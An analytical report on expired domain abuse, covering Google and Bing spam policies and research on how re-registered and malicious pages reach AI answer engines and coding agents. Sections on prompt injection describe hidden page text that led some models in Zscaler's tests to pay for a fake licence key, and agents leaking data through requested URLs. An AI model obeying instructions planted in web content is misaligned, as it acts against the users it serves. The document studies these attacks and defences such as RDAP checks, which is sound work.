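On 5 March 2024 Google announced a spam policy against what it calls expired domain abuse. This is where somebody purchases an expired domain and repurposes it "primarily to manipulate search rankings", by hosting content with "little to no value to users". Google gives three examples:

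- affiliate content, which earns a commission on sales, on a government agency's former site
- commercial medical products on the former site of a non-profit medical charity
- casino content on a former elementary school's site

The medical example describes Larkmoor almost exactly, but a case has to meet every part of the definition, and each part leaves some room for dispute.

Google's definition requires that the domain expired and that somebody purchased it. Registering a released name presumably counts as a purchase, as does winning an expiry auction. Read literally, the definition excludes a sale by a holder who never let the name lapse. It would therefore exclude the revival of The Unofficial Apple Weblog if the new owner bought the domain from Yahoo. However, Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects, including types it hasn't listed.

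Google doesn't define "repurposed". Its medical example, a shop on a charity's former site, shows that the new content can stay in the same field, since both could deal with asthma but serve different purposes. The revived *Daily Tidings* is harder to classify because it published local news under the old name. Google's rule against scraping would fit it better, since it covers copying articles and changing them slightly, for example by substituting synonyms.

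Google's policy applies only if the buyer's main purpose is to manipulate rankings. Outsiders can't observe that purpose, but Google says people who abuse expired domains generally don't expect visitors to arrive except through search engines, so a site with regular customers, a newsletter or new links of its own would look less suspicious. Google also writes that it is "fine to use an old domain name" for a new, original site that puts people first. The Larkmoor walking club would pass, even if its page on asthma ranked well because of the charity's links.

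Finally, the content must have little or no value. The remedy company could argue that its page on cleaning a spacer helps parents. Google's rule on affiliate pages makes a similar distinction. It accepts sites that add something useful, such as original reviews, and objects to those that copy the seller's descriptions. A careful guide with a product link at the end would be much harder to judge than a page of copied advertisements.

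Google also justified the policy by saying that repurposed domains can mislead people into thinking the new content belongs to the older site, according to its Keyword blog announcement, quoted in TheDomains' *Google adds Expired Domains Abuse to their report spam tools* (2024). But the policy's definition doesn't require that anyone be misled. A casino on a school's domain meets it, even though hardly anyone would think the school runs the casino. A good imitation of a charity may not meet it if the buyer had a purpose other than ranking.

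### Cases that fit the definition badly

| Case | Does the buyer mainly want rank? | Little or no value? | Expired domain abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casino on a school's former domain | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |
| Remedy company on Larkmoor's domain | Probably | Disputable if its guide is good | Yes, going by Google's example |
| False health article in good prose on a former clinic's domain | Unclear | Only if the reviewer checks the medicine | Doubtful |
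| Propaganda site that doesn't depend on search | No | Disputable | No |
| Dormant domain | Nobody can tell yet | There is no content to judge | Not until it publishes something |
| Walking club's site | No | No | No |

Suppose a clinic closes and the new holder of its domain publishes a fluent article telling parents to stop a child's preventer inhaler as soon as the wheezing stops. The advice is dangerous, but the policy's definition mentions value, not accuracy. A reviewer without medical training would see clear writing on a suitable subject at an address that looks like a clinic's, and software that judges quality from the text might also miss the danger. The new holder may even believe the advice and have designed the site to help people.

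Other Google rules might apply, such as its scam and fraud policy, which covers attracting people to a site on false pretences. That policy would probably cover a holder who poses as the clinic, but it is less clear whether it covers one who publishes under his own name.

Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025), the instructions for its human raters, apply more directly to the article. They give the lowest rating to a page with harmful claims that contradict well-established expert consensus, whoever publishes it, and to a health page that gives no information about who is responsible for it. But Google uses these ratings to assess how well its ranking systems work, not to demote individual sites. The guidelines also state that harmful misinformation can be especially hard to identify, because a rater may have to research the claim elsewhere.

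A propaganda site can fall outside the policy for a different reason. Suppose a political group buys a closed local newspaper's domain to give its claims a respectable address, then shares links to the site through messaging apps and social networks. The group would do this even if search engines didn't exist, so manipulating rankings is not its main purpose. Other sites' links to the old newspaper may still raise the site in search results.

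The rater guidelines are broader here too. They define expired domain abuse in nearly the same way, but describe the buyer's purpose as "primarily to benefit the new website owner", which could plausibly include a political benefit. They also give the lowest rating to sites that look like news sources but exist to manipulate readers for somebody's political or financial gain. The spam policy, which determines penalties, has kept the narrower wording about rankings.

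A dormant domain has no content, so it can't break a rule about hosting content, and there is no new text to compare with the old. The registration record is the only early sign of repurposing. Google can therefore act only after the holder publishes. That may be soon enough to protect most people who will ever search for the topic, but an answer engine that fetches pages live can read the new page on its first day.

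### How Google enforces it

Google enforces its policy on expired domain abuse mainly through automated systems, and uses human reviewers when it thinks they are needed. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. If a reviewer imposes a penalty, which Google calls a manual action, the site's owner is notified through Search Console and can ask for reconsideration. An automated demotion comes with no explanation. Search consultant Marie Haynes warns site owners in her *QRG Jan 2025 update* that Google won't tell them if it is suppressing a site on suspicion of this tactic. Outsiders therefore can't count the domains that the policy has affected.

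Anyone can report a suspected case to Google, which added expired domain abuse to its spam report form at the end of May 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024). But Google says it uses reports to improve its detection systems, so a clinic's report about the remedy company might not lead anyone to review that company's site.

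Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025) reports that Google revised its rater guidelines on 23 January 2025 to match its spam policies more closely. By September 2025 the guidelines told raters how to spot an expired domain. One clue is an address that looks like an elementary school's when the content is about something else. This kind of mismatch helps raters spot the casino but not the remedy company, because an address with "asthma" in it suits a page about spacers.

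Google also improves its automated systems, including SpamBrain, its AI-based spam detector, and announces the larger changes as spam updates. The September 2026 update was the fourth that year. Daily Pakistan's *Google's New Spam Update to Shake Up Search Rankings Worldwide* (2026) reports that the earlier ones took about 19.5 hours in March, just over two days in June and nearly three days in August. The latest ran from 24 September to 8 October. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026), Google would not disclose what share of searches the update affected, and it applied to only some of Google's spam policies. It is not clear whether the policy on expired domain abuse was one of them. A repurposed domain that lost its place in search results in early October may have lost it because of expired domain abuse, or because its pages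 were copied or mass-produced.

Someone who keeps moving the same business from one expired domain to another risks further penalties from Google. Google treats creating new sites to continue breaking its policies as circumvention, and may respond by removing more of a site from its results or excluding it from features such as Top Stories.

### How much the policy has changed

The policy hasn't ended the practice. In the summer of 2025, more than a year after Google announced it, Muzammil and colleagues found over 3,000 gambling sites among recently re-registered names. Wikipedia's volunteers were still working through batches of gambling takeovers in late 2024. Neither finding shows how well these sites rank on Google. A gambling operator might buy a school's old domain to reach visitors who follow old links, or to rank on a search engine with laxer rules. There might also have been far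 more such sites without the policy.

Even with good ranking data, it would be difficult to tell whether Google's new spam policies caused a fall in the rankings of repurposed domains in March 2024. Google launched a large core update, which changed several of its main ranking systems, on the same day as the policies and a spam update. A better test would track a sample of re-registered domains for months before and after that date, alongside domains of similar age and subject that had kept their owners. It would also separate the re-registered sites that changed subject from those that kept the old one.

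Some people who advise website owners think the policy affects only crude cases. Practical Ecommerce and Haynes both call Google's examples extreme. Practical Ecommerce thinks Google is targeting aggressive cases, though it may later extend the rule to more common uses. Haynes thinks a site is unlikely to suffer merely because its domain had an earlier owner. Businesses often buy a competitor's site and redirect it to their own, which she considers probably fine in many cases. But if such a business had lost a lot of traffic, she might suggest removing the redirects just in case.

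Both sources may lean towards a narrow reading of the policy because their readers want to know what they can still get away with. The policy's text is wider than they suggest, because it covers selling medical products on a medical charity's old site, which is not a crude mismatch. The sources may well be right about enforcement. A system that looks for a mismatch between a domain's past and present will find a casino much more easily than a seller of medical products, and Google has published nothing to show that it regularly finds both.

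### Bing's rules and AI answers

Bing seems to have no rule that names lapsed domains. Microsoft rewrote its Webmaster Guidelines in February 2026, and Search Engine Journal's account of the new abuse sections does not mention one. Microsoft's statement for the European code of practice on disinformation lists spam tactics including cloaking (showing search engines something different from what visitors see), link schemes and keyword stuffing, but it does not mention lapsed domains either.

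The closest rule concerns "inorganic site structure". Microsoft's *Some Thoughts on Website Boundaries* applies it to private blog networks, which are groups of domains that are effectively one website and exist to pass links to other sites. Someone who re-registered twenty expired domains and pointed them all at one shop would probably break this rule, but the remedy company would not, because it has only one domain.

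Microsoft applies its existing rules to AI answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) reports that the guidelines now cover Microsoft's assistant Copilot and "grounding" results, which Bing supplies to AI systems as material for their answers. A site that breaks the rules may become less eligible for these uses or lose its place in Bing's index. The update also added a full section on prompt injection and extended the rule on keyword stuffing to text engineered to attract AI citations. If the remedy company hid instructions to a chatbot in its page, it would break the rules on prompt injection regardless of how it got the domain.

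On 15 May 2026, Google similarly expanded its general definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026) reports. The definition covers both AI Overviews (summaries that appear with search results) and AI Mode (which answers questions in a conversation). PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that the change applies existing rules and adds no new ones.

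Google's definition of expired domain abuse still refers only to search rankings. Buying an expired domain to get a page cited in AI Mode, regardless of where the page ranks, would fall under the general definition of spam but not under this one. This may matter little in practice, since Google could act against the buyer in either case.

A penalty in ordinary search may not keep a page out of AI answers. According to a January 2025 headline in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Spam*, Google could show sites with manual actions in AI Overviews. The 2026 wording of the policies makes clear that they apply there, but it doesn't guarantee that every penalised page will disappear from the answers. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on why manipulation of AI answers is hard to stop at the source.

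Google's wording also applies only to Google Search. It doesn't mention the Gemini app or the tools developers use to connect Gemini to Google's results, although these would presumably benefit if Google demoted a repurposed domain in its index. Other companies don't have to follow Google's or Microsoft's penalties. OpenAI, for example, has its own index, and ChatGPT has cited casino pages on re-registered domains.

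## What has been observed in AI answers and agent searches

Four things have to happen before an answer engine misleads Larkmoor's parent with the remedy company's page. They form a chain.

| Link | What happens in Larkmoor's case |
|---|---|
| Return | The engine's search still brings up the charity's address for a question about spacers |
| Fetch | The engine opens that address and reads the company's text |
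| Adoption | The answer repeats the company's advice |
| Citation | The parent sees the charity's domain beside the advice and finds nothing odd about it |

The chance that the whole chain holds is r × f × a × c, where each letter is the chance that one link holds if the links before it have held. If any of these chances is close to zero, the parent is fairly safe. Researchers have measured them on different systems and with different kinds of bad page, so multiplying their results would be misleading. We can still ask which link each observation supports and whether it involved a lapsed domain.

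### Casino lists on charities' old domains

The ChatGPT answers that cited casino pages come from a July 2025 report by James Brockbank on the website of Digitaloft, the search-marketing agency he runs. He asked ChatGPT to recommend online casinos and bookmakers, and looked into the history of the domains it cited.

When Brockbank asked about casinos that require no deposit, ChatGPT cited a page on the former domain of an arts charity that closed in 2018. About 9,100 other websites linked to the domain, including the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg. The page promoted casinos outside GamStop, the British scheme that lets people bar themselves from gambling sites. Asked about the best bookmakers, ChatGPT used lists on the former domains of a drug and alcohol charity, another charity and a bag retailer. Brockbank also found casino pages on sites he believed had been hacked.

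In these four cases, most steps in the chain seem to have occurred. ChatGPT's search must have returned the pages, and the answers used them to support recommendations. A citation doesn't show whether ChatGPT loaded the page live or read a stored copy, but either way it had the new holder's text, since the charities never published casino lists. The index had probably replaced the old site's content with the new and still ranked the site well.

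The citation is less convincing here than it would be for Larkmoor. A reader may wonder why an arts charity's address appears beside a casino recommendation, whereas a parent would hope to see an asthma charity cited.

Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* describes the findings as personal testing, not a comprehensive study. Brockbank doesn't report how many questions he asked or how many citations he checked, so his examples don't show how common such citations are. He chose gambling because he found so many cases there. He identified the arts charity from archived pages, which show that a site's content changed but not whether its domain expired or was sold.

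He concludes that ChatGPT is "absolutely not filtering out" content on repurposed domains. His examples don't show this, because he saw only the pages that got through. He would have found much the same examples if a filter had blocked nine in ten such pages.

### Did the old links cause the citations?

Brockbank has no doubt that the arts charity's domain was cited because of its authority. In the newsletter announcing the report, he promised it would reveal how ChatGPT evaluates trust, authority and freshness, but a set of chosen examples can't show that. The 9,100 referring domains are consistent with his explanation, but several other explanations fit the examples too.

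Every source of this kind that ChatGPT showed him was dated within the previous month, and he thinks ChatGPT tends to select recent pages. A site's owner can put any date on a page, so a page could benefit from this tendency without any inherited links.

Few honest pages may also have been available. Online casinos licensed in Britain have to take part in GamStop, so a reputable British publisher has little reason to recommend casinos outside it. An engine that answers the question anyway has to draw on pages that are mostly advertising.

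A page can reach AI answers without old links or search optimisation if nobody else has written about its subject. In an experiment reported in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025), Luo, Peng and colleagues invented a cryptocurrency trading platform and published documentation for it, including code that would send a user's private key to the site's operator. The answer engine Perplexity repeated the code with all eight models they tried, and told users where to put their own key.

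Brockbank's examples could even have arisen by chance. Muzammil and colleagues found that gambling operators buy lapsed domain names in large numbers. If 60 of the 100 casino lists that match a question were on re-registered domains, an engine that picked five lists at random would cite three from those domains on average.

The hacked sites count slightly against his explanation. ChatGPT also cited casino pages on the sites of a Californian lawyer and an American summer camp, which presumably have far fewer than 9,100 referring domains. He doesn't give their counts, though, and even a lawyer's site may have more links than the average casino page.

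To separate these explanations, a researcher could register 40 lapsed domains, 20 with thousands of referring domains and 20 with only a few. She would put four short pages on each, all recommending invented products. Two would cover a crowded subject, such as kitchen knives, and two would cover a subject hardly anyone writes about, such as repairing an obsolete make of accordion. Within each subject, one page would have this month's date and the other a date two years earlier. She would reword the pages so that search engines don't discard them as duplicates, and assign the wordings to domains at random so that no single wording decides the result.

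She then asks several answer engines matching questions over a few weeks. The answers show which pages the engines cited, and her server logs show which pages they fetched live.

| If the cause is | She should find |
|---|---|
| Inherited links | More citations for the well-linked domains, whatever the date or subject |
| Recent dates | More citations for the pages with this month's date, on both kinds of domain |
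| Few honest pages | Citations for the accordion pages on both kinds of domain, and hardly any for the knives |

The causes could also interact. For example, old links might matter only on crowded subjects, where an engine has many similar pages to choose from. With 160 pages, she could detect a large interaction but might miss a small one.

Well-linked domains for this experiment would cost more than the roughly $7 each that So and colleagues paid for theirs. The researcher would also be repurposing expired domains to see how they rank, which is close to what Google's policy forbids, and would have to remove the pages afterwards.

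A cheaper test, which needs no domains, would be to use OpenAI's list of the pages a model consulted to compare the casino pages it cited with those it read but didn't cite. If the cited pages had no more inbound links than the others, authority probably didn't determine which ones the model cited. It could still have affected which pages the search returned.

### Unregistered domains that searches still return

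In October 2026 the security company AIR Security described the "Web Hole", its term for an abandoned domain that still appears in search results and that an attacker could take over. Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит*, reports that AIR tried about 2,000 queries typical of AI assistants, examined roughly 6,500 sites, and found 36 sites in the results whose domains nobody had registered.

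That is 0.55% of the sites. The share of queries that returned such a domain would be 1.8% if each domain came up for exactly one query, and a different query each time. It could be higher or lower, because one dead site might come up for several queries and one query might return several dead sites.

Both of AIR's example domains are .com names, so the search engine was probably still returning sites that its crawler couldn't have loaded for at least 35 days before the domains were released. Larkmoor's page could therefore stay in an index through April and May, even if the crawler tried to load it during that time.

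None of the 36 domains could have misled anyone while unregistered, because an agent opening one would have got an error. The finding supports the return link but does not test the other three. Antipov notes that AIR offers no evidence of mass break-ins through free domains.

The 36 domains AIR counted were ones an attacker could have bought. Like Carlini and colleagues' count of expired image domains, AIR's count leaves out domains that somebody had already re-registered, which matter more to a parent asking about spacers than those still available. Some of the other 6,464 sites may have changed owners years ago.

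Lagonsin (2026), in *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites*, reports that AIR compared two ways of getting harmful content into search results. An attacker could build a site, wait until it ranks well and then change the content, or take over an abandoned site that still ranks. AIR considers the takeover easier. That is plausible for a single page, but the attacker is limited to the subjects that available domains already rank for.

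AIR has a commercial interest in the result. The page with its earlier report on coding agents, *Plugin4Shell*, also advertises scanners for agents and their add-ons, and after Web Hole AIR advised checking web content before an agent reads it. The number 36 would be hard to exaggerate, since a registration lookup shows whether a name is free. The choice of queries leaves more room for exaggeration. AIR wrote them to resemble what an assistant might search for, and its two examples concern a Python error and a feature of an old web framework. Programming questions may well lead to more abandoned sites than questions about banks, for example.

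Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Sends Users to 404 Pages Nearly 3X More Than Google* describes a much larger study, in which the marketing company Ahrefs analyzed 16 million addresses. The study counted dead pages of every kind, including addresses that the assistants had made up, so its size doesn't make it stronger evidence of the same thing.

### Malicious results in coding agents' searches

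AIR next looked for pages that were already malicious. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) describes the WebSec Benchmark, which AIR published on 23 November 2026. AIR began with 8,684 recorded sessions in which open-source coding agents fixed real software problems. It kept the 850 sessions with the most searching and wrote 50 plausible searches for each.

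AIR then sent 4,719 queries to eight search APIs, which let programs search the web, and checked more than 282,000 results. It loaded each page twice, once as an agent and once as a browser, to catch sites that show agents and browsers different content. Fifty searches for each of 850 sessions would make 42,500 queries, so the 4,719 must be a selection. Faisal doesn't explain how AIR chose them.

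All eight services AIR tested returned known malicious content, in 0.8% of searches on the safest service and 2.2% on the riskiest. Altogether, 534 searches returned such content, which is 1.4% of the 37,752 searches AIR would have run if it sent every query to every service. AIR also counted 1,026 cases in which a service returned content that was malicious or merely risky.

Web holes are one of the six attack patterns in the benchmark, alongside prompt injection and misspelt package names. Faisal gives no separate figure for them. Even if all 1,026 cases came from re-registered domains, they would make up at most 2.7% of the searches, and the real share must be smaller because AIR found other kinds. The case Faisal describes in most detail is a page that linked to malware and was built to rank first for questions about cryptocurrency projects. He doesn't report that its domain had ever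 lapsed.

The benchmark also can't detect every problem that might arise on a re-registered domain. A scanner for malicious content would presumably pass the remedy company's page, which gives bad advice but contains no malware or hidden commands.

AIR hasn't published its queries or its scanner, so for now nobody outside the company can examine the tool behind its ranking of the eight services, which lists Firecrawl as the safest and You.com as the riskiest. Faisal says independent researchers have begun testing the same idea with a public method, but he reports no results.

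### From a search result to a cited claim

An answer engine can retrieve a malicious page without citing it in the answer. To measure how often this happened around the end of 2024, Luo and colleagues collected 100 malicious sites, had a model extract five keywords from each, and queried seven answer engines with the keywords. ChatGPT Search retrieved more malicious addresses than most, about three per query, but cited only 13.2% of them. Perplexity Pro cited 70.7%. The Chinese assistant Doubao cited 67.6%, usually with a warning.

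ChatGPT included an average of about 0.4 malicious addresses per answer. The rate is high because the researchers took their keywords from the malicious sites themselves. When they rephrased the keywords as ordinary questions, more of ChatGPT's answers contained no malicious addresses. Companies have replaced the models since then, so the gap between products may have changed.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT's caution would extend to a re-registered domain. If ChatGPT rejected pages because their text looked like a scam, it might have rejected some of the casino lists, but if it relied on the domain's reputation, a charity's old address would have helped the page get through. Brockbank's examples, from some months later, show that a few such pages got into answers.

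A few words in the pages a research agent reads can be enough to get a product into its answers. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes a Cornell Tech study in which researchers added text to pages after an agent had retrieved them, without changing the live web. About 13 words recommending an invented product got it into 38% to 51% of the answers. Spreading the message over several pages raised this to as much as 62%. In another test, the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agent read, and Southern reports that it still got into 30% to 53% of sessions.

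The researchers tested three open-source agents with text planted on community sites such as Reddit. Someone who re-registers a lapsed domain can fill a whole page with the false claim, but a page that only praises one product may look less convincing to a model than a comment in a real discussion, which gains credibility from the people around it. Nobody seems to have run the same test with pages on re-registered domains.

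The figure for several pages is the most worrying, because someone who owned five expired domains on related subjects could publish the same claim on all of them. The sources would then seem to agree, as they did with the copied *Daily Tidings* stories.

The citation link has the least evidence. Brockbank's examples show a charity's domain appearing beside the new holder's recommendations, but neither he nor the other researchers asked readers how they interpreted it. Researchers could study the effect on readers with a fairly simple experiment, showing people the same advice about spacers with Larkmoor's address, with the company's own address and with no citation, and asking how likely they would be to follow it.

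### Whether AI search is safer than ordinary search

Luo and colleagues also compared the seven answer engines with Google and Bing, using 40 new queries made from malicious sites that they collected between January and May 2025. They switched on safe search in Google and Bing, then checked 1,453 addresses from the first pages of the two search engines and 1,422 from the AI answers. Google and Bing returned malicious addresses for more of the queries than any of the answer engines did, which is the main evidence against treating AI search as the weaker system.

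The researchers give two reasons. People who run malicious sites design them to rank well in ordinary search. The researchers had also reported all the malicious addresses to the AI companies before collecting the comparison data, and the companies had started to fix the problem. The paper doesn't mention a similar warning to Google or Microsoft.

The measure also favours answers with few links. The two search engines gave about 18 addresses per query (1,453 over 80 searches), and the seven answer engines gave about 5 (1,422 over 280). If 2% of addresses were malicious in both, a page of 18 links would have about a 30% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.30), and an answer with 5 links would have about a 10% chance. The answer engines would look three times as safe without being any better at rejecting bad pages. People do benefit from seeing fewer bad links, but they may also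 rely more heavily on each link they see.

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which AI search engines blocked 98.2% of traditional search spam at the retrieval stage, although tactics aimed at language models still reached the stage where the model writes its summary. Netcraft gives 99.78% for what seems to be the same study, from Fudan University. The two figures may count different stages of filtering, but both suggest that AI search engines filter out most traditional spam.

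These findings provide little evidence about lapsed domains. Luo and colleagues drew their malicious sites from databases of phishing pages and similar threats, which would not normally include a casino list or a page about herbal remedies. They also removed sites where an intruder had added a malicious page to a harmless domain. An engine could reject nearly all known phishing sites and still cite the remedy company, because Larkmoor's domain has a clean record and good links. AI search may therefore be safer than ordinary search for most questions and still be poor at noticing that a trusted domain has a new holder.

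### Repeating a claim and obeying an instruction

In the cases so far, harm has occurred when an answer repeated a false claim and someone believed it and acted on it. Luo and colleagues recount that in November 2024 a developer lost about $2,500 after running code that ChatGPT Search had passed on as correct. The code sent him to a fake site, where he gave away his private key.

Prompt injection does harm as soon as the agent follows the injected instructions, even if nobody believes what the text says. Suppose the remedy company adds a hidden line telling any assistant to email the user's contacts about its products. An assistant with access to the parent's email could send the messages before she has read its answer, while one that only writes answers could not send them.

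The harm an instruction on a web page can do depends on the agent's permissions, because the words have no effect until the model responds by using one of its tools, such as a command line or a payment service. Forcepoint, a security company quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), considers a browser assistant "low-risk" if it can only summarise, but a high-impact target if it can send emails, run commands or process payments. Even permission to open web pages is useful to an attacker, because an agent can leak private data by putting it into the address it requests.

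Restricting an answer engine's tools wouldn't help Larkmoor's parent, because a summary with bad advice on asthma is just as dangerous from a system that can only write.

The distinction is less clear for agents that act on what they read. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes tests by the security company Zscaler on two scams it found online. One was a page posing as the documentation of a Python library, with hidden text telling coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. When Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 models, four made the payment. Those four may have obeyed the hidden text as a command, or they may have believed that the library needed a key and paid for one to finish their task. Requiring the user's approval for payments would help in both cases, while training a model to ignore commands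 in web pages would help only in the first.

The other scam was a look-alike of a cryptocurrency service, with hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged it legitimate only when they had no reliable reference for the real service. When Zscaler gave the models the genuine site for comparison, none judged the look-alike legitimate. This defence would be harder to use for a lapsed domain, because the new holder's page is at the genuine address and the charity has no other site.

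Attackers do publish instructions of this kind, though there is little sign so far of coordination. Google searched an archive of two to three billion crawled pages a month and found that malicious examples rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found one page with a complete PayPal transaction for agents to carry out. Neither company saw evidence of sophisticated campaigns, although Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains. Help Net Security's account doesn't give the number of pages that were on re-registered domains.

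An unattended agent also removes the citation step, because no person has to find the source convincing. In the path that AIR described, Claude searches, opens a page with a second tool, and receives a model's summary of the page. Lagonsin points out that users of such tools may have little chance to see the text the model extracted before the agent acts on it. A user who later opens the same page in a browser might not find the instruction either, because AIR found sites that show agents and people different versions.

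## Checking whether a source has changed hands

When an agent runs unattended, no one is there to notice that an asthma charity's site now sells herbal tea, so someone has to check the source before the page reaches the model. Search and answer engines are well placed to do this because they may have crawled the domain before it lapsed. Sites that cite a source can also check it, and the former owner can sometimes prevent the problem.

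### Registration records and DNS history

The easiest check is to look up the domain's registration. RDAP, the successor to WHOIS, normally returns the current registration's creation date, status and nameservers. Suppose an answer engine stored Larkmoor's page in February 2026 and RDAP returns a creation date of 15 May 2026. The live page then comes from a later period of ownership than the stored one, and the engine shouldn't treat it as an update by the charity.

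Once a crawler has stored the company's page in June, that comparison shows nothing wrong. The engine then needs the creation date it recorded earlier because, as Thottungal Valapu and colleagues explain, RDAP shows when the current registration began but not whether the domain was registered before. If the engine recorded a creation date of 2011 in February and finds 2026 in June, the old registration must have ended.

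Some registries make these checks harder. Estonia's .ee has no RDAP server, replies for Germany's .de leave out the registration date, and query limits cause some lookups to fail. The researchers still completed 149 million queries about 113 million domains from 2023 onwards, so large-scale checking is still possible.

If there is no date, gaps in the DNS record can help. But Larkmoor's name is missing from the zone file for only 35 days, from 10 April to 15 May, so the researchers' 80-day rule would treat the charity's and the company's epochs as one. A 30-day threshold would separate them, but it would also mistake more technical faults for changes of owner.

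Registrars hide most holders' names, partly because of European privacy law, so an engine usually can't tell whether a domain went to a stranger or back to its old owner. It can still tell that a domain lapsed and was registered again, because the creation date is new. Sales are much harder to detect, because the holder's name may be all that changes in the record. Registrars could publish the date on which a domain last changed holders without naming them, but a transfer between two branches of one company would then look like a sale to a stranger.

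An expiry auction leaves few signs, but one is a change of nameserver. The registrar normally disconnects the old site before the sale and the buyer then connects a new one, so an engine that logs nameservers might record two changes within weeks. But sites also move to new servers for ordinary reasons. In an interview reproduced in BusinessGhana's *Scammers snatch up expired domains vexing Google*, Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, gave the example of the technology news site TechCrunch. It had passed through several corporate owners, any of which might have moved it to new servers, and its nature didn't change when AOL bought it.

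An engine can also compare the page with an archived copy. For Larkmoor, comparing who claims responsibility for each page and where its links lead would be more useful than comparing subjects, because both pages are about spacers. The company could copy the charity's name and address, but it would probably have to link to its shop to earn anything.

| Sign | Released and re-registered | Sold at an expiry auction | Innocent causes |
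|---|---|---|---|
| New creation date | Yes | No | The old owner bought the name back; an honest buyer took it |
| Gap in the zone file | Yes | No | A technical fault; a temporary suspension |
| New nameservers | Usually | Usually | A move to another hosting company |
| Page unlike the archived copy | If the buyer changes it noticeably | If the buyer changes it noticeably | A redesign or an ordinary update |

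### Withdrawing trust when a domain lapses

A check can work without judging a domain's new holder. PyPI, the main public store of Python software, explains in *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) how it checks email addresses this way. Anyone who takes over the domain in a user's address can receive the user's mail, request a password reset and possibly publish software from the account. In 2022, someone bought the domain used for a package called ctx and delivered malware through it, according to TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks*.

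PyPI now checks the status of the domains in its users' email addresses. If a domain enters its redemption period, PyPI marks the address as unverified and sends no password resets to it. Between early June and mid-August 2025, it unverified more than 1,800 addresses, about 1,500 of them in the first batch.

PyPI describes the checks as daily but also gives an interval of 30 days. It probably runs the job every day and checks each domain once every 30 days. That is just often enough, because redemption for a .com name also lasts 30 days. If Larkmoor's treasurer had a PyPI account under the charity's domain, PyPI would withdraw verification between 10 April and 10 May, before the remedy company could get the name.

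The check misses transfers in which the domain doesn't expire, because PyPI assumes that both parties have agreed to them. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary sale, but a name sold at an expiry auction also skips redemption, and its former holder may not know about the sale. PyPI gives no estimate of how many takeovers the check has prevented. The check matters most for accounts that haven't been active since the start of 2024, because PyPI requires a second login factor for the rest.

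A search engine could act on the same signal by dropping a domain's pages from its results when the domain enters redemption and restoring them if the owner renews. This would have removed the 36 unregistered domains that AIR found in search results. It would have produced hardly any false alarms, because nobody can load a page from a domain that no one holds.

The engine should keep a record of the lapse when it drops the pages. Otherwise the company's site may appear in June as a new site with fifteen years of links from clinics. With the record, the engine can ignore links that its crawler first saw before the current registration, much as Google's patent on historical data suggests. The patent's method estimates when a site changed, but a registration record gives the exact date if the name was released. The rule could still fail if a clinic redesigns its website and the crawler treats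 an old link at a new address as new.

### How EchoLoc judges the new site

A new creation date doesn't show whether the new holder is doing harm. Muzammil and colleagues' EchoLoc system, which they used for their 2025 count of re-registrations, finds re-registered domains and then classifies their sites as malicious or benign.

EchoLoc finds re-registrations in a frequently updated feed of WHOIS records. Most previous studies compared daily zone files, which many country registries, including those for .uk and .fr, don't publish. EchoLoc then uses DNS logs from Infoblox's customers to pick out names that people still look up. In the 2025 trial, Infoblox's threat records already covered about 43,000 of the 66,000 re-registered names that customers queried, which left 23,000 to examine.

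For each of those, EchoLoc tries to collect a screenshot and the page's HTML, and it succeeded for 88% of them. If a site is empty, EchoLoc tries only once more, a week later, so it may miss a buyer who leaves the site blank for a month.

EchoLoc uses the CLIP model to convert each screenshot into a list of numbers, then groups sites that look alike. It examines one random site from each group and applies the verdict to the rest. This cut the remaining work by 55%, but if the verdict on the chosen site is wrong, the error is applied to the whole group.

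Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the screenshot and HTML. It returns a threat score from 0 to 10, a score for its own confidence, a one-word category and a short explanation. The prompt tells it to consider whether the site could be harmless. The researchers found that malicious and benign sites overlapped at threat scores of about 4 to 6, so they left the final verdict to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It uses five groups of features:

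- the words in GPT-4o's explanation
- the site's category and a risk level for that category
- a compressed version of the screenshot data
- 15 indicators from the HTML, such as hidden code or words like "casino"
- GPT-4o's two scores

The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 re-registered domains that a security professional had labelled by hand, 26% of them as malicious. They also tested it without some of its features.

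| Features used | Overall accuracy | Malicious sites it found | Flagged sites that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML and screenshots | 96.0% | 83% | 97% |
| GPT-4o's assessment | 95.5% | 97% | 84% |
| Both | 98.1% | 95% | 95% |

Without GPT-4o, the classifier missed about one malicious site in six. With GPT-4o's assessment alone, it found nearly all of them but raised more false alarms. Combining the two gave a better balance between missed sites and false alarms than either did alone.

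In the trial, EchoLoc labelled about one in six of the 23,000 sites malicious. The overall malicious share of 13.9% may be a little low, because EchoLoc seems to have counted names as benign when it couldn't collect their pages. This happened with 12% of the names it tried, yet the published totals class every name as either malicious or benign.

EchoLoc may miss sites aimed at people at home because the logs cover only organisations. It would probably also fail to flag the remedy company's site. The company's page has no casino words or hidden code, and EchoLoc's features describe only the new site, not how it differs from the charity's. EchoLoc's first stage would detect that Larkmoor's domain has a new registration, which would be more useful to an answer engine than the final verdict.

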